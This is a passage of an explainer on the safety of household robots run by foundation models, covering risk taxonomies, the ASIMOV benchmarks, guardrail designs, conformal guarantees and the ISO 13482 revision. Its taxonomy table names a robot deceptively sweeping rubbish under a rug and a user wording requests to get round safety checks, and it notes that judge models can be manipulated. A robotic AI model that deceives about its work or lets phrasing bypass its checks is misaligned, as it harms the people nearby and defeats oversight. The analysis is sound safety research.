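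The harm is still physical, so they place physical and semantic safety on a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, whether an action is safe depends more on context, and more time passes between the mistake and the harm. The cart hits the wall within seconds, but a blanket may catch fire long after the robot has gone to another room. A ten-second test, like those for the walking robots, would end before the failure occurred.

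Some unsafe states also look just like safe ones. A robot that can't smell may be unable to tell spoiled milk from fresh, and better reasoning won't help.

### Two ways to divide up the risks

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks by source. *Contextual hazards* arise from the situation. *Misalignment* means the robot acts against people's values even though the user means no harm. *Adversarial actors* misuse or attack the robot.

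| Source of risk | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual hazard | Physical | The robot drops an object |
| Contextual hazard | Semantic | It serves peanuts to someone with an allergy |
| Misalignment | Reasoning | It plans to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance |
| Misalignment | Action | It fetches a bag of crisps as planned but crushes them |
| Misalignment | Content | It makes a rude gesture |
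| Misalignment | Deception | It sweeps rubbish under the rug |
| Adversarial actor | Misuse | A user words a request so that it gets round a safety check |
| Adversarial actor | Security | An attacker edits a warning sign out of the camera image |

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* divides safety into three kinds. *Action safety* covers physical limits, such as those on collisions and forces. *Decision safety* means that the action makes sense in its context. *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. A robot can have action safety without decision safety, for example if it gently sets a soft toy down on a hot stove while staying within every limit on force and speed.

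The two schemes sort failures differently. Sinha and colleagues classify the crushed crisps as misalignment, but they could equally be a failure of action safety, which includes using suitable force. Attackers have their own category in one scheme, while in the other they threaten both actions and decisions. Sinha and colleagues use the power cut twice, once to show that safety depends on context and once as an example of misaligned reasoning. The categories work well as a checklist, but a company that counted failures by category would get different totals depending on who sorted them.

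### Feeling safe and being safe

A robot that never harms anyone can still feel unsafe if, for example, people can't predict how it will respond to a command. Sinha and colleagues name two properties of movement that help. Motion is *legible* if an onlooker can tell early what the robot is trying to do, and *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

Researchers usually measure perceived safety by asking people. The Godspeed questionnaire, published in 2009, has them rate how they feel on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. If one resident scores 5 on the anxious-to-relaxed scale and another scores 1, the average of 3 hides that the second is anxious. Legibility is easier to measure directly, for example by filming an arm reaching for one of two cups and recording how early viewers guess which one.

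An arm with excellent brakes that reaches quickly past someone's face may be physically safe and still alarm them. A robot that feels safer than it is is probably more dangerous. A soft, slow robot that has behaved well for months feels safe, so people stop checking what it leaves on the heater. Sinha and colleagues point out that soft materials make collisions less harmful, but soft materials also make people feel safer, and that feeling may extend to hazards that padding doesn't reduce.

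Perceived safety also affects physical safety, since a startled person may step back and fall, but it gets less attention. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with social and ethical questions such as trust.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has built the best-known series of tests for semantic safety and named it after Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots three laws. In 2009, roboticists dismissed those laws as impossible to program because they were written in English, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the series. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. The paper also describes a way to generate written rules for robots, called constitutions, and automatically amend them so that the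 robot's judgements agree more often with people's.

The early tests consist of questions about pictures and written scenarios, some based on American injury reports. People judged whether each situation was safe, and a model's score is the share of cases in which its yes-or-no verdict matches theirs (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025).

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, which uses generative models to turn real injury reports and operating limits into images and videos. One part tests whether a model can judge how badly someone could get hurt. Another gives the model the limits of a particular robot, such as the force it may use, and checks whether the model respects them. A third shows videos in which a danger develops. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, reports that every major model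 of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30 percent of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) compares it with other models on following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The table gives the percentages from that paper's chart, as copied in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026).

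| Model | Following safety instructions | Noticing people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 83.4 |

Only four months separate the two Gemini models. The newer one may understand safety much better, or its training may have included more questions of this kind. DeepMind did train an earlier model in the family on ASIMOV questions. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rank in opposite order on the two tests, so neither is simply the safer model.

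A model that recognises a danger may still act badly. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which many models noticed hazards but failed to plan and act safely. Newer benchmarks therefore test what the model does. DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic together with ER 2, and Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities it tests:

- refusing tasks that break operating limits
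- stopping the robot when hardware fails or someone comes too close
- holding back tasks that the movement software probably can't perform
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

DeepMind's announcement gives no score for it. *LEASH* (2026) later tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on a benchmark called RoboRisk. Even the best model made harmful choices, and harm rates ranged from 9 to 77 percent. The benchmark is designed to find dangerous situations, so a robot would cause harm less often in ordinary use.

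Some tests also check the order of actions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), IS-Bench contains 161 household scenarios with 388 risks and checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right point. A robot that turns off the stove only after wiping it has taken the right steps, but too late to avoid the danger. Most such tests still take place in simulated homes, according to the same review.

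### What a score says about untested situations

A tester who maps a walking robot's safe states can choose a resolution, such as 0.2 m/s, because speeds have an order and 1.0 m/s lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Household situations have no such scale. "Give her the blueberry" and "give her the halved blueberry" differ by one word, yet one may be dangerous and the other safe. Software can calculate how similar two instructions are, but similar instructions needn't be equally safe. A correct answer about one situation therefore doesn't show that answers about similar situations will be correct.

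Danger can also come from a combination. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that is told to clean the kitchen and mixes bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. A tester who tried each cleaner separately would find nothing wrong.

Suppose that 30 yes-or-no facts about a kitchen could matter, such as whether the stove is hot or a child is present. These facts allow about a billion combinations, so a benchmark of 750 situations would cover fewer than one in a million of them. But eight well-chosen situations are enough to include every combination of any two facts. At least one would have the bleach and ammonia together. The eight could still miss a danger that requires a combination of three facts, and they would miss any danger that depends on a fact outside the 30.

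The 342 clean runs gave an upper limit for the walking robots' overall failure rate, but this score can't do the same for the household robot, because injury reports aren't a random sample of the situations it will encounter. They describe accidents that people have, and a robot may make mistakes that hardly any person would. A robot that scores 98 percent could also be wrong about every choking hazard, if those make up less than 2 percent of the questions.

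*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* concludes that closing the remaining gaps will enable AI systems to meet industrial reliability standards. That seems optimistic. ER 2 was wrong in 7 percent of cases, though some of its errors may have been false alarms. If someone came within a metre of the robot 20 times an hour and the model missed 7 percent of these encounters, it would miss more than one an hour. At that rate of encounters, SIL 2, the reliability grade discussed for the humanoid's stop, allows less than one miss in 20 million.

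### One safety method or two?

The guardrails team argues for separate mechanisms because a filter that enforces physical limits can't detect when handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision. The team also doubts that a single network could learn both tasks, because real-world data contains very few catastrophes. And if the only safeguard is the model's own training, nothing stops the robot when the model is wrong.

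They propose two gates outside the model. The *decision gate* checks each plan and sends bad ones back, so it should reject a plan to put the toy on the stove. The *action gate* then checks the motor commands, using safety filters like the cart's. DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also uses layers, combining reasoning about common-sense dangers with separate low-level systems that, for example, avoid collisions.

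Sinha and colleagues leave open whether physical and semantic safety need separate techniques. They see no clear line between the two and warn that separate layers can together produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, the decision gate might approve putting a hot pan on an empty counter, and a child might put a hand there a second later. The action gate would still allow the movement, because it is slow and gentle and breaks no limit.

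One attempt at a unified method extends reachability analysis, the method used for the cart, to camera images. A network compresses each image into a list of numbers and learns to predict how the robot's actions will change those numbers. People mark which images show a failure, such as spilled coffee, and the program works backwards from those failures. Engineers therefore don't have to describe a spill in terms of positions and forces. But the method depends on the network's predictions being accurate, and Sinha and colleagues note that such networks predict poorly in situations missing from their training data.

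Some spoken rules can be turned into physical limits, although no force limit can express the rule about blueberries. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "do not exceed 5 N on cable". A language model can translate this into a force limit, which a conventional filter then enforces. Even if the filter comes with a proof, the proof doesn't cover whether the model recognised the cable correctly.

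For now, the case for separate gates is stronger, because engineers can already prove properties of the physical gate and shouldn't give that up. The decision gate is less reassuring, because if it runs on the same kind of model as the planner, both may overlook the same danger. The guardrails paper itself says that language models used as judges can hallucinate and that attackers can manipulate them.

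### Can learned constraints carry a guarantee?

A guarantee is possible for the household robot, but it is weaker than the cart's. Sinha and colleagues recommend more work on *conformal prediction*, which uses past examples to limit a model's error rate without assuming that the model is accurate.

Suppose a network gives every planned action a danger score. An engineer collects 99 actions that people have judged unsafe, and the robot refuses any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of these. A new unsafe action from the same mix of situations is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when it is ranked with the others by score. It escapes refusal only if it lands in one of the lowest five, so the robot lets through at most 5 percent of unsafe actions on average. This is true even if the network's scores are inaccurate, though the robot would then also refuse many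 harmless requests.

With 99 examples of unsafe actions, the engineer can't guarantee a rate below 1 percent. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take at least 999,999. Zhang and colleagues say that data on failures and near misses is scarce, and Sinha and colleagues point out that collecting it may put people in danger. Simulated examples are easier to get, but the guarantee would then cover only the mix of situations in the simulator.

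The 5 percent is an average over one mix of situations, like the limit on falls for the walking robots. The guarantee no longer holds when the mix changes, for instance when a family has a baby. Nobody can measure everything that might change in a home the way an engineer can measure how much a cart's brakes vary.

### The revision of ISO 13482

The international standard for household robots dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval on 24 July 2025, according to its catalogue. In June 2026, ISO still listed the draft as awaiting approval.

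*Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2026) criticised the revision in an interview with Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The magazine's introduction says that the revision sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no enforcement mechanisms. Lee makes the narrower claim that the standard lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for dangers that come from the way people and robots affect each other.

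The magazine's version is overstated, at least for the draft that ISO put to a vote in 2024. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) has a binding annex on how reliably safety functions must perform. It also has sections on mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot, and the last two include verification. ISO standards generally become binding only through laws or contracts, and the draft has annexes that relate it to European machinery law.

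Lee's narrower criticism is better supported. The draft's annexes give example test methods for braking distance and for robots that board lifts, but none for autonomous decisions, and the examples are only guidance.

Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal, and says that older people, often the intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. A footnote in the draft partly addresses this. It requires manufacturers who use the standard figures for how fast people approach a machine to consider whether those figures suit elderly people and children, but leaves manufacturers to find better ones.

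The 2024 draft also appears to cover fewer kinds of harm. ISO (2014) included pets and property where appropriate, but the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so it might not cover a robot that scorches a blanket without hurting anyone.

Lee doesn't think manufacturers can solve the problem by restricting where the robot may work, as a factory can. Children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, and a robot that is safe only without them isn't much use there. If the final text has no common test for decisions either, two manufacturers could choose different lists of household situations, and only one might include the blueberry.
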